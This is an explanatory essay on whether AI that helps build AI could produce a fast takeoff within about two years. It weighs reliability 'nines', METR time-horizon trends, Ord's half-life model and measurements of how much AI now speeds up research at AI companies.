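# Whether AI that helps build AI leads to fast takeoff within about two years, and whether a human-level limit stands in the way

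## The two arguments and the terms they use

A fast takeoff means AI going from roughly human level to far superhuman in months or a few years, rather than decades. The usual reason for expecting one is that AI systems do part of the work of developing AI, and better systems can do more of it, so each improvement should arrive sooner than the last. In one version of this argument, improvement is measured by reliability, and a fast takeoff follows within about two years. The opposing view is that a system's intelligence limits how reliable it can become. If so, human-level AI would move that limit but not change the pace of progress.

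### What the words mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people do. It could take over the whole job of an accountant who works from home, including the odd requests that no manual covers. Definitions vary, and Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, recalled a stricter one in Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, a podcast interview from October 2025. He said OpenAI originally defined AGI as a system that could do any economically valuable task at human performance or better. That included physical work, and Karpathy considers it a major concession that people now leave it out. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describing "powerful AI" as matching or exceeding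 Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, a standard that hardly any human worker would meet.

Automation of AI research means that AI does the work of developing AI: having ideas, writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. Full automation means that the work needs no humans. Karpathy built a small example of partial automation, an agent called autoresearch that looked for ways to improve the training of a small language model. Fortune (2026) reported that applying twenty of its tweaks to a somewhat larger model sped up training by 11%.

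Each nine of reliability is a tenfold cut in the failure rate. A coding agent that fails to fix 100 of 1,000 bugs has one nine (90% success), one that fails on 10 has two (99%), and one that fails on 1 has three (99.9%).

*From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, describes a well-known fast takeoff scenario. In it, companies run perhaps 100 million copies of an AI that can do AI research, the copies make a decade's worth of algorithmic progress in a year or less, and vastly superhuman systems follow. But "fast" is ambiguous. The textbook of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, defines slow takeoff as gradual improvement over months or years, so a smooth two-year transition might count as slow by that definition. A takeoff can be both smooth and fast. Scott Alexander, in his blog Astral Codex Ten, compared the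 situation to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous from one millimetre to the next but too steep to ski.

### From Good's machine to the march of nines

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* traces the feedback idea to Alan Turing and the British mathematician I. J. Good in the 1950s and 1960s. Good gave the idea its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good declined to speculate about how the later machines would work.

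Good's argument for an intelligence explosion starts with a machine far more intelligent than any human, and it doesn't establish how long each generation of machines would take. The argument people make today starts with much less capable systems that help human researchers, and it concludes that fast takeoff will follow within about two years.

The timetable came from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and suppose AI researchers of human level take over the work behind that trend while running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

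2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

All the doublings after the first happen within a single two-year period. Ord (2026) describes this model in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and notes that it leaves out two constraints. In practice, the trend has needed more and more labour and capital to continue, and manufacturers can release new generations of chips only so quickly.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, called Solomonoff's process a speed explosion to distinguish it from Good's intelligence explosion, and noted that neither implies the other, since machines could get smarter without getting faster, or the reverse. Marcus Hutter kept this distinction in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) and also asked whether intelligence has an upper bound. The argument that better AI brings the next improvement sooner relies on both kinds of gain, so anyone making it has to show that gains in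 intelligence lead to gains in speed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, later recast Good's argument along these lines, as a question about what a mind gets back when it invests thought in improving itself, and discussed the growth rates of this "cognitive reinvestment".

Chalmers was cautious about dates. He allowed decades to get from human-level AI to AI beyond the best human, and decades more to reach AI as far above us as we are above mice, though he did not think "within years" was unreasonable. Bolder forecasters have a poor record. According to Chalmers, Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Yudkowsky predicted in a 1996 essay that a singularity would come by 2021, an estimate Yudkowsky later dropped.

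Engineers have long counted nines of reliability for servers and other equipment that must not fail, and Karpathy brought the term into the argument from his work on self-driving cars. In the October 2025 interview, he described getting from a demo to a product as a "march of nines", in which every nine takes the same amount of work. A Hacker News thread on the interview, *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents*, drew more than 800 comments. One commenter applied the passage to AI in general, arguing that capability looks exponential on any fixed test, but each next step is also exponentially harder, so progress is linear over a longer period.

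Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, also asked Karpathy whether a million copies of him working in parallel would set off an intelligence explosion. Karpathy said yes, but that it would be "business as usual". He said compilers, search engines and code editors had already helped engineers build the next round of tools faster, and he expected AI to keep economic growth at about 2% a year. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, objected in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that AI was already speeding up AI progress substantially and would do so more as it improved. He could not see how Karpathy could accept an intelligence explosion and leave its feedback out of his forecast.

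Karpathy has since changed his mind about what agents can do, which is a separate question from how much work each additional nine of reliability takes. Two months after the interview, he tried newer coding agents and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* opens its account of that year with this reversal. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic to help launch a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026).

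### The arguments, premise by premise

Here is the case for a fast takeoff in terms of nines. The question in italics after each step tests that step.

1. AI systems contribute to AI research. *How much faster does the research go with their help?*
2. Better systems contribute more, so research speeds up as its own products improve. *When is that enough to keep progress accelerating with no more people and no more hardware?*
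3. Each nine of reliability therefore takes less time than the one before. *What does a nine cost, and what can slow the loop?*
4. Therefore AI passes from human level to far beyond it within about two years. *Is there much room above the human level, and does the two-year figure follow?*

Even if we grant the first three steps, the conclusion doesn't follow merely from each nine taking less time than the last. Suppose the first nine takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Then any number of nines would arrive within 24 months. But if the nth nine takes 12/n months (twelve, six, four, three, and so on), each still takes less time than the last, yet the total grows without limit, and the tenth nine arrives after about 35 months. The slower series might still be enough, since a takeoff does not need infinitely many nines. That depends on how many nines separate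 a human-level system from a far superhuman one, and there is no agreed figure.

There may not even be a sensible way to convert reliability into intelligence. Nines measure how rarely a system fails on some set of tasks. Ord uses the example of the average time between failures, a common measure in engineering, which can rise to infinity just because the system now gets 100% of those tasks right. The system could still be poor at learning on the job or at having new ideas, if the tasks never required either. So the claim that a more reliable system is more intelligent needs its own support. The most natural place to look for it is AI research itself, where fewer mistakes might let a system complete longer projects.

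The case against runs as follows.

1. A system of a given intelligence can reach only so many nines, however long it works. *Does reliability have such a ceiling?*
2. AGI would be more intelligent than the systems before it, and so would raise that ceiling. *By how much, and does intelligence stop near the human level too?*
3. A higher ceiling on reliability does not make progress any faster. *What happens to the pace of research once the researchers make fewer mistakes?*
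4. Therefore AGI brings better systems and no takeoff. *Do the reliability ceiling and the unchanged pace, taken together, rule one out?*

This second argument has no standard statement comparable to Good's. Karpathy's "business as usual" view is similar, since he too expects more capable AI without a change in the rate of growth. But he was talking about the economy, and his "march of nines" has no upper limit.

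Its weak point is the third premise, because a limit on how capable AI can become differs from a limit on how fast it improves. Ord treats the two separately because capability levels off under a ceiling but keeps rising under a cap on the rate of improvement, either linearly or at a steady exponential rate, depending on the kind of cap. Someone could accept that there is a reliability ceiling at every level of intelligence and still expect the ceilings to rise faster and faster, if each smarter system builds the next one more quickly.

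A defender of the argument could reasonably reply that if today's systems are close to their reliability ceiling, extra effort from them achieves little, and further progress requires a more intelligent system. The pace would then depend on how often such systems arrive, which might have more to do with the time needed to build and train them than with their predecessors' intelligence. But this is a claim about bottlenecks, which could be true or false whether or not reliability has a ceiling.

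### When do the two years start?

"Within two years" needs a starting point, and there are at least three candidates.

One possible start for the two-year period is AI's first useful contribution to AI research, which has already happened. Ord lists minor examples from 2016, when researchers used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks, and from 2022, when AI designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices. No takeoff followed within two years of either date, so anyone who starts the period at a useful contribution must mean a bigger one than these. AI now makes bigger contributions. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them. But this kind of help increases gradually, so any threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

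Full automation of AI research is a clearer point from which to count the two years, and it has not happened yet. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains so far fall short of what an intelligence explosion would need, but they take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years. A claim that counts from full automation is conditional, so it can be right even if full automation takes until 2040.

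The two years can also be counted from the arrival of AGI. AI that does nearly all intellectual work could presumably do nearly all AI research, but the reverse does not necessarily follow. Chan and colleagues think companies may automate AI research before most other work because it happens on computers and often has clear measures of success. In that case, much of the acceleration could be over before AI counted as AGI. AGI would arrive later still under OpenAI's original definition, which includes physical work.

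The same forecast can count as fast or slow depending on where the takeoff is said to start. Tom Davidson, who models the economics of takeoff, predicted about three years from AI that can do 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to AI that can do all of them, and significantly superhuman AI within a year after that, as Astral Codex Ten summarised it. That makes the takeoff up to about four years long if it starts at the 20% mark, but at most one year if it starts when AI can do every job. The length of the takeoff in Aschenbrenner's scenario also depends on the starting point. Situational Awareness puts superintelligence perhaps less than a year after AGI, but it also allows for early automated researchers in 2026 or 2027, full automation and a tenfold speed-up by 2028, and superintelligence by the end of the decade.

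The definition of the endpoint also varies. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, asked about an argument in which AI does nearly all research and development and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years. This argument concerns the rate of progress in technology as a whole, which could lag well behind AI, whereas takeoff concerns the level AI reaches. The median respondent did not expect such an acceleration but gave it substantial credence, and answers had hardly changed since 2016.

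## What a nine of reliability is and what it costs

Reliability matters most in work with many steps. Suppose an AI agent gets each step right 99% of the time, the job has 100 steps, and a mistake at any step ruins the job. The agent's chance of success is then 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step it succeeds 90% of the time, and at 99.99% (four nines) it succeeds 99% of the time (two nines).

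An extra nine of reliability also lets an agent take on a task ten times as long with about the same chance of success. With two nines per step (99%), it has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps, and with three nines (99.9%), it has the same chance of getting through 1,000. Fewer mistakes could therefore let AI systems take on longer research projects.

This arithmetic assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that the agent never fixes one. Real agents catch some of their errors, and checking or repeated attempts can raise the success rate for the whole job well above the product of the success rates for each step.

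A count of nines also means little without a definition of one attempt. In the interview with Karpathy, Patel said human drivers make about one mistake every 400,000 miles, or every seven years. That is between five and six nines per mile, between four and five nines per ten-mile trip, and less than one nine per year of driving. In aviation, the unit is the flight hour, and the US regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion hours, or nine nines, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

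### A half-life for AI agents

For AI agents, the most common unit is a task of a given length. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs an agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the agent's success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the success rate on this curve is 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes a skilled person. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

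Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple model of these curves. An agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a human, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. If T50 is the 50% time horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is the same arithmetic as for chained steps, but the result doesn't depend on how finely we divide the task.

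To find the horizon for some other success rate p, set S(t) equal to p and solve for t:

Tp = T50 × log2(1/p)

Log2(1/0.99) is about 0.0145, so the 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon. The 99.9% horizon is 1/693 of it. Each further nine divides the horizon by about ten, because when failures are rare the failure rate is almost proportional to the length of the task. The example below uses an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR thinks its current tasks can measure reliably.

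| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Horizon of this agent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 16 hours |
| 80% | about 1/3 | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| 99% | 1/69 | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 83 seconds |

### How many months a nine takes

To gain a nine at the same task length, an agent needs its 50% horizon to grow about tenfold, which takes log2(10), or 3.3, doublings. METR originally found that the horizon of the best models doubled every seven months. At that pace a nine takes 23 months, which Ord rounds to two years. If the horizon doubled every four months, a nine would take 13 months.

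In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the doubling time with a larger set of tasks. The new estimate was 196.5 days over the whole record, or 21 months per nine, and 130.8 days for models since 2023, or 14 months per nine. (METR corrected a fitting mistake that March, so these figures may have changed.) The older set of tasks gave 165.3 days for the period since 2023, or 18 months per nine, with an uncertainty range of 129 to 211 days. Changing the tasks therefore shortened the estimate for that period by four months per nine, though the new doubling time is still just inside the old range.

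Newer models are hard to place on the trend. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. That thirteenfold range is wider than the change in time horizon that one nine of reliability makes on Ord's model. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

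If the faster pace holds, with horizons doubling every 131 days, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours today would need about three years to reach 99.9% reliability on tasks that take a full eight-hour working day. Its 50% horizon would have to grow by 8.4 doublings to 8 × 693 hours, which is nearly three years of full-time work.

While the horizon doubles at a steady rate, each nine takes the same amount of time. The case for a fast takeoff depends on each nine taking less time than the one before, which requires the doubling time to keep shrinking. The faster pace since 2023 is some evidence for that, but a single change of pace could have many causes, including bigger budgets and new training methods, and it may not repeat. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential trend fitted much better than a hyperbolic one, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking.

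### Where agents depart from the model

On Ord's model, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. That is a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Across models, the 80% horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. The gap was much wider for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gave its 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes, the latter about the same as for older models. Ord's formula would give an 80% horizon of 93 minutes.

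The more slowly METR's fitted logistic curve falls with task length, the more the agent's horizon has to grow to cut the failure rate tenfold. If we extend the curve implied by those two figures for Opus 4.5, each nine takes about 5.7 doublings of the horizon instead of 3.3, or about two years at 131 days per doubling. The same curve puts the 99% horizon at seven seconds, which is hard to believe. A few odd or broken short tasks could be enough to distort the curve that much.

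METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. In its 2025 paper, METR couldn't confidently measure even a 95% horizon. Estimates of how many doublings the second and third nines take are therefore extrapolated from success rates of 50% and 80%. METR expects the trend to be similar at higher success rates because the two horizons it can measure have grown at nearly the same pace, doubling every 207 and 204 days in the 2025 paper. That is reasonable, but the number of doublings a nine takes depends on the shape of the curve of success rate against task length. Similar doubling times don't reveal that shape, because any curve that keeps its shape as it moves towards longer tasks has horizons that all double at the same rate.

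Ord has since given up the constant failure rate. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes him concluding in 2026 that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Zhao also cites an analysis by Hamilton, who fitted curves of the form

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

where s sets the scale and κ the shape. When κ is 1 this is Ord's original model, and when κ is below 1 the danger is greatest early on. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans. That sounds like good news for agents on long tasks, but it makes nines more expensive. If failures cluster near the start, even short tasks catch many of them, and the scale has to grow by a factor of 10^(1/κ) to cut failures tenfold. Hamilton's range for AI works out at 3.7 to 5.5 doublings per nine, or 16 to 24 months at the faster pace.

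Zhao objects that these curves can't show what happens within a task. If every task had a constant failure rate, high for some and low for others, agents would fail the hard tasks quickly. The long tasks they completed would then be mostly easy ones for their length, and the overall failure rate would seem to fall. Ord had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

There is good evidence that tasks differ in this way. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated runs provide a sharper test. If Ord's original model held for every task, the length at which four runs all succeed half the time would be four times shorter than the usual horizon. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that found it to be only about 2.3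 or 2.4 times shorter, depending on the set of tasks. Runs of the same task therefore have the same outcome more often than they would if failures were independent.

For five frontier models in the older data, Zhao's own analysis of METR's runs rejects the hypothesis that the average failure rate stays constant or declines within a task, though it relies on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao allows that the failure rate may rise as a task goes on, or that human time may be only a loose guide to how difficult a task is for AI. GPT-5's record makes the second explanation plausible. If it is correct, many failures come from particular things an agent can't do, and making fewer slips won't be enough to gain the next nine.

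Ord's model fits better when the steps of a long task resemble each other. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested agents in 10,664 runs on tasks of adjustable length. A geometric decline in success, meaning a constant chance of failure at each step, best fit the results in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models were nearly perfect up to some task length and then failed abruptly. The kind of task affected how steeply success fell almost as much as the choice of model did.

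### Nines on real research tasks

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and agents do worse on messier tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete OpenAI researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, still well short of one nine (90%).

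The longer tasks take about twice as long, so Ord's squaring rule predicts success rates on them of 5% in March and 21% in October. The actual rates were 13% and 35%. Success therefore fell more slowly with length than a constant failure rate implies, which would happen if some tasks were much easier than others of the same length.

For both groups of tasks, the improvement over those seven months is equivalent to slightly less than one doubling of the horizon. At that pace, gaining a nine takes about two years, compared with 14 months on METR's faster trend. The comparison is rough because researchers may hand over harder work as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

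In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures like these to argue that forecasts based on METR's data badly overstate what agents can do in practice. Naam finds that METR-based estimates of the 80%-success horizon are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if it stayed constant, real work would trail the benchmark by about 22 months and each nine would still take as long as before. Naam also says the gap is growing, which is more damaging to the forecasts because nines would then arrive more slowly in real work than on the benchmark. However, Naam's evidence for OpenAI's slower growth covers only June to October, a short period for judging a trend.

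### Karpathy's march of nines

Karpathy's claim that every nine takes the same amount of work comes from his time leading self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022. He told Patel that the team got through "maybe three nines or two nines" in about five years, or 20 to 30 months per nine. Ord's model, with METR's original doubling time, gives 23 months. That it falls within Tesla's range is probably a coincidence, since Tesla was improving a single product and METR's trend covers successive general models.

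This is thin evidence. Karpathy was speaking from memory, wasn't sure of the count, and gave no failure rates. He also measured time, while his claim is about work. If the team and its computing power grew over those years, equal time per nine would mean that the later nines took more work. And if AI came to do much of the work, the same amount of work per nine could take less and less time.

Later nines may be harder because engineers have to find failures before they can fix them. A car that fails on one trip in 100 produces 100 failures in 10,000 trips. At one failure in 1,000, it takes 100,000 trips to collect as many. Each nine makes the search ten times longer, unless a bigger fleet or a good simulator can run the extra trips faster. Karpathy similarly described how using a product in the real world reveals pockets of behaviour that need patching. On this view, it is fairly optimistic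 to assume that each nine takes the same amount of work.

Patel doubted that the history of self-driving carries over to language models. He argued that much of that decade went into basic perception and common sense, which today's general models already have, so applying them to a new field might be more like bringing a working self-driving car to a new city. Karpathy partly agreed, granting that software is far easier to change than anything physical, but he thought general models still have many gaps. He also considered software engineering the harder problem in some ways, because it is much broader than driving and one security mistake can expose the data of hundreds of millions of people.

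Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986, and around 2014 Karpathy took a faultless ride through Palo Alto in a car from Waymo, Google's self-driving project. In October 2025 he still called the job "nowhere near done". There were few driverless cars, they didn't pay for themselves, and he believed that more remote staff were helping them than passengers might expect. In 2026, driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, but Karpathy's test for success is self-driving so widespread that people no longer need a driving licence, and they still do. The years since Karpathy's ride are a better guide to how long the nines take than the four decades since 1986, because for much of that longer period the technology barely worked well enough to demonstrate. Even the later years are a guide only for a field in which mistakes can kill.

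### Does reliability rise as fast as accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues asked whether agents become more reliable as their average scores improve. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24, too many to tell 90% reliability from 99% on the full set.

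They ran each task five times under the same conditions. They also ran the tasks with five rewordings of the instructions, with faults injected into the agent's tools at a rate of 20%, and with changes to the data format, and asked the agents to rate their confidence. They then calculated twelve measures in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The overall score is the average of the first three groups. They report safety separately because averaging could obscure a rare disaster.

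By this measure, reliability has not kept up. Over 24 months of releases, the overall score rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed on some attempts, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled broken tools well, but many had trouble when someone reworded a request. Agents' stated confidence moved closer to their success rates, but on GAIA they got no better at telling which of their answers were wrong.

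This doesn't mean that agents have stopped gaining nines, because the consistency score measures how much an agent's runs agree, not how often they succeed. For a task that an agent solves in a share p of its runs, the score is (2p − 1)². An agent that fails all five runs scores a perfect 1, the same as one that succeeds every time. If it improves to three successes out of five, its score drops to 0.04. An agent that starts to solve tasks it could never solve before can therefore look less reliable while its failure rate falls. If accuracy gets close to 100%, consistency has to recover, because the score approaches 1 as p does.

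Even so, the findings matter for anyone who wants agents to work unsupervised. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work, yet unacceptable if no one does. If AI research is to continue without humans, the agents have to do that reviewing themselves.

Another kind of reliability is whether a model admits that it doesn't know an answer or guesses. Suppose two models each know the answers to 90% of the questions on a test. If the first guesses wrongly on half of the remaining questions and the second on one in twenty, the first gives wrong answers to 5% of all questions and the second to 0.5%.

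That difference adds a full nine of reliability when we count false statements, even with no difference in knowledge. It doesn't increase the number of completed tasks, since a model that admits it is stuck still hasn't finished the job, but someone who can trust the admission at least knows where to look.

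## How much AI now speeds up AI research

Researchers already use agents that are less than 90% reliable, which can still help overall if someone catches the failures. According to OpenAI, its agents still need a good deal of human steering, especially on complex tasks, yet by mid-August 2026 the median member of its research staff was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay.

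It is hard to say how much AI now speeds up AI research, partly because people answer with three different measures: the share of the work that AI does, the increase in each researcher's output, and the increase in the pace of AI progress. AI's share of the work is the easiest to measure and usually sounds the most dramatic.

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, 20 on code and 20 on everything else, such as choosing experiments, reading results and talking to colleagues. If AI writes 80% of the code, the researcher spends 4 hours writing the rest and another 4 instructing the AI and checking its code. The same work now takes 28 hours, so output rises by a factor of 40/28, or about 1.4. It would rise fivefold only if research were all coding and the AI's code took no time to request or check. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly and perfectly, this researcher's output would only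 double.

Progress speeds up by less than output does, because testing new ideas also takes compute. If labour and compute matter equally and compute stays fixed, the pace of progress rises with the square root of labour. In this example, where AI writes 80% of the code, 1.4 times the output makes progress about 1.2 times as fast.

AI can also write a high share of the code without saving any time. If an engineer still writes 100 lines a day by hand and now has AI add 400 lines of tools that nobody needed much, AI writes 80% of the new code. For this reason, Redwood Research guessed in October 2025 that engineers might be less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90% of their code.

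### How much of the work AI does

Before Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June. Anthropic's leaders have given figures of 90% or more, but those figures include scripts and experimental code that never reach the main codebase.

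A stricter measure is the share of work that AI does with people supervising only at a high level. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite measurements that Anthropic published in September 2026, in which this share of research and development rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. People were more closely involved in the remaining three quarters or so. If the 26% took no human time and AI gave no help with the rest, output would rise by a factor of 1.35.

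OpenAI's figures show a similar change in how people work. Until June 2026, its agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. But running time measures effort, so an hour an agent spends on a dead end counts as much as an hour spent solving the problem.

OpenAI reported in its July 2026 announcement of GPT-5.6 that the share of its research compute used to run models that write code internally had grown 100-fold in six months (quoted in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). The share must have started below 1%, since it can't exceed 100%. If it started at 0.05%, it is now 5%. OpenAI didn't give the share itself, but Cunningham and colleagues think spending on this is probably still low compared with salaries and experiments. The increase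 shows that OpenAI now considers AI coding worth computing power it could have used for experiments, but it doesn't show how much research resulted.

Agents do some kinds of research work much more than others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. OpenAI used the list to sort its agents' output into six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output in every category grew between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the output. This may understate the agents' role in planning, because OpenAI measured output in tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), and a decision to drop a project takes far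 fewer tokens than the project's code.

All of these are counts of activity. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also points out that benchmarks, the main source of data on the subject, may not reflect how much companies really automate or what effects that automation has. The paper proposes metrics that companies and others could track instead.

### How much more a researcher gets done

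In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since the measure counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, as they would have with no AI. Anthropic considers that estimate plausible but probably somewhat high.

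Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times the code should mean for output as a whole. The simplest version of his calculation uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function, in which research needs both code and other work and each can partly make up for a shortage of the other. If people spent a share β of their time on code before AI, code output has risen by a factor M, and AI helps with nothing else, then a researcher's total output rises by

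U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is √8, or about 2.8.

Nobody knows how well code can substitute for other work, but the answer changes the estimated rise in output very little. If code is a poor substitute, people spend less of their time coding once AI speeds it up. To produce eight times as much code in those few hours, they must code much faster, and they have many hours free for everything else. For example, when AI speeds up coding 23-fold, coding falls to 17% of working time and output rises by a factor of 2.75. If code is a good substitute, people spend more of their time coding, so they can produce eight times as much code with a smaller speed-up per hour. Coding is then 4.8 times as fast and takes up 83% of working time, and output rises by a factor of 2.9.

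The result depends much more on whether the new code is as good, line for line, as the old. Kwa takes up several reasons it might not be:

- AI may speed up routine code more than code where mistakes are costly. Allowing for that brings the estimate down to between 2.3 and 2.7.
- AI may use more lines to do the same thing. Ten developers in an earlier METR trial wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Taking the middle of that range as well brings the estimate down to about 2.
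- People may write code that is barely worth having because it is now so cheap, or because working with agents is fun.

An earlier survey by Anthropic gives some evidence that staff use AI for extra work of low value. It found that 27% of the work they did with Claude would otherwise not have been done, including nice-to-have dashboards and exploratory work that wasn't worth doing by hand. Some of this extra work is still valuable. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Nobody would have spent four years on it, so the gain to Anthropic is the value of the fixes, which could be much less than four years of an engineer's salary.

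Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone make an Anthropic researcher about 2.5 times as productive. This leaves out any help AI gives with the half of the job that isn't coding. A 1.3-fold speed-up in that half would raise a simpler version of his estimate from 2.8 to 3.2. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

#### Trials and surveys

A randomised trial would avoid most of these assumptions. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly assigning their tasks to be done with or without AI. AI made the developers about 20% slower, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The result is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, because the models were from the Claude 3.7 Sonnet generation and the developers had little practice with them. It is still the best evidence of how wrong people can be about their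 own productivity, since METR asked the same people about the same work it had timed.

METR ran a second trial in late 2025, but Kwa explains that developers by then so preferred working with AI that METR could no longer measure its effect this way. If the people who gain most from AI refuse to work without it, a trial includes only those who gain less. Participants may also withhold the tasks for which they most want AI. Developers' reluctance to work without AI is some evidence that the tools had become useful, though developers in the first trial also believed AI was helping them.

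METR therefore went back to surveys. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. It asked separately about speed (how much longer the same tasks would take without AI) and value (how much more their work was worth with AI). The median answer was 3 times for speed and, depending on the wording of the question, between 1.4 and 2 times for value. The two can differ because a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in ten minutes instead of a day may add almost nothing to the project.

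Even the answers about value are probably too high. METR's own employees, who know how badly the developers in its trial misjudged themselves, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. METR could see the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample also wasn't representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and many of the other respondents were METR staff or their contacts.

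The trend in self-reports is more informative than their level if people exaggerate about as much each time. METR's respondents put the value of AI at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. But they gave all three answers in one sitting, so the 2025 figure relies on memory and the 2027 figure is a guess. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would be a better test of the trend.

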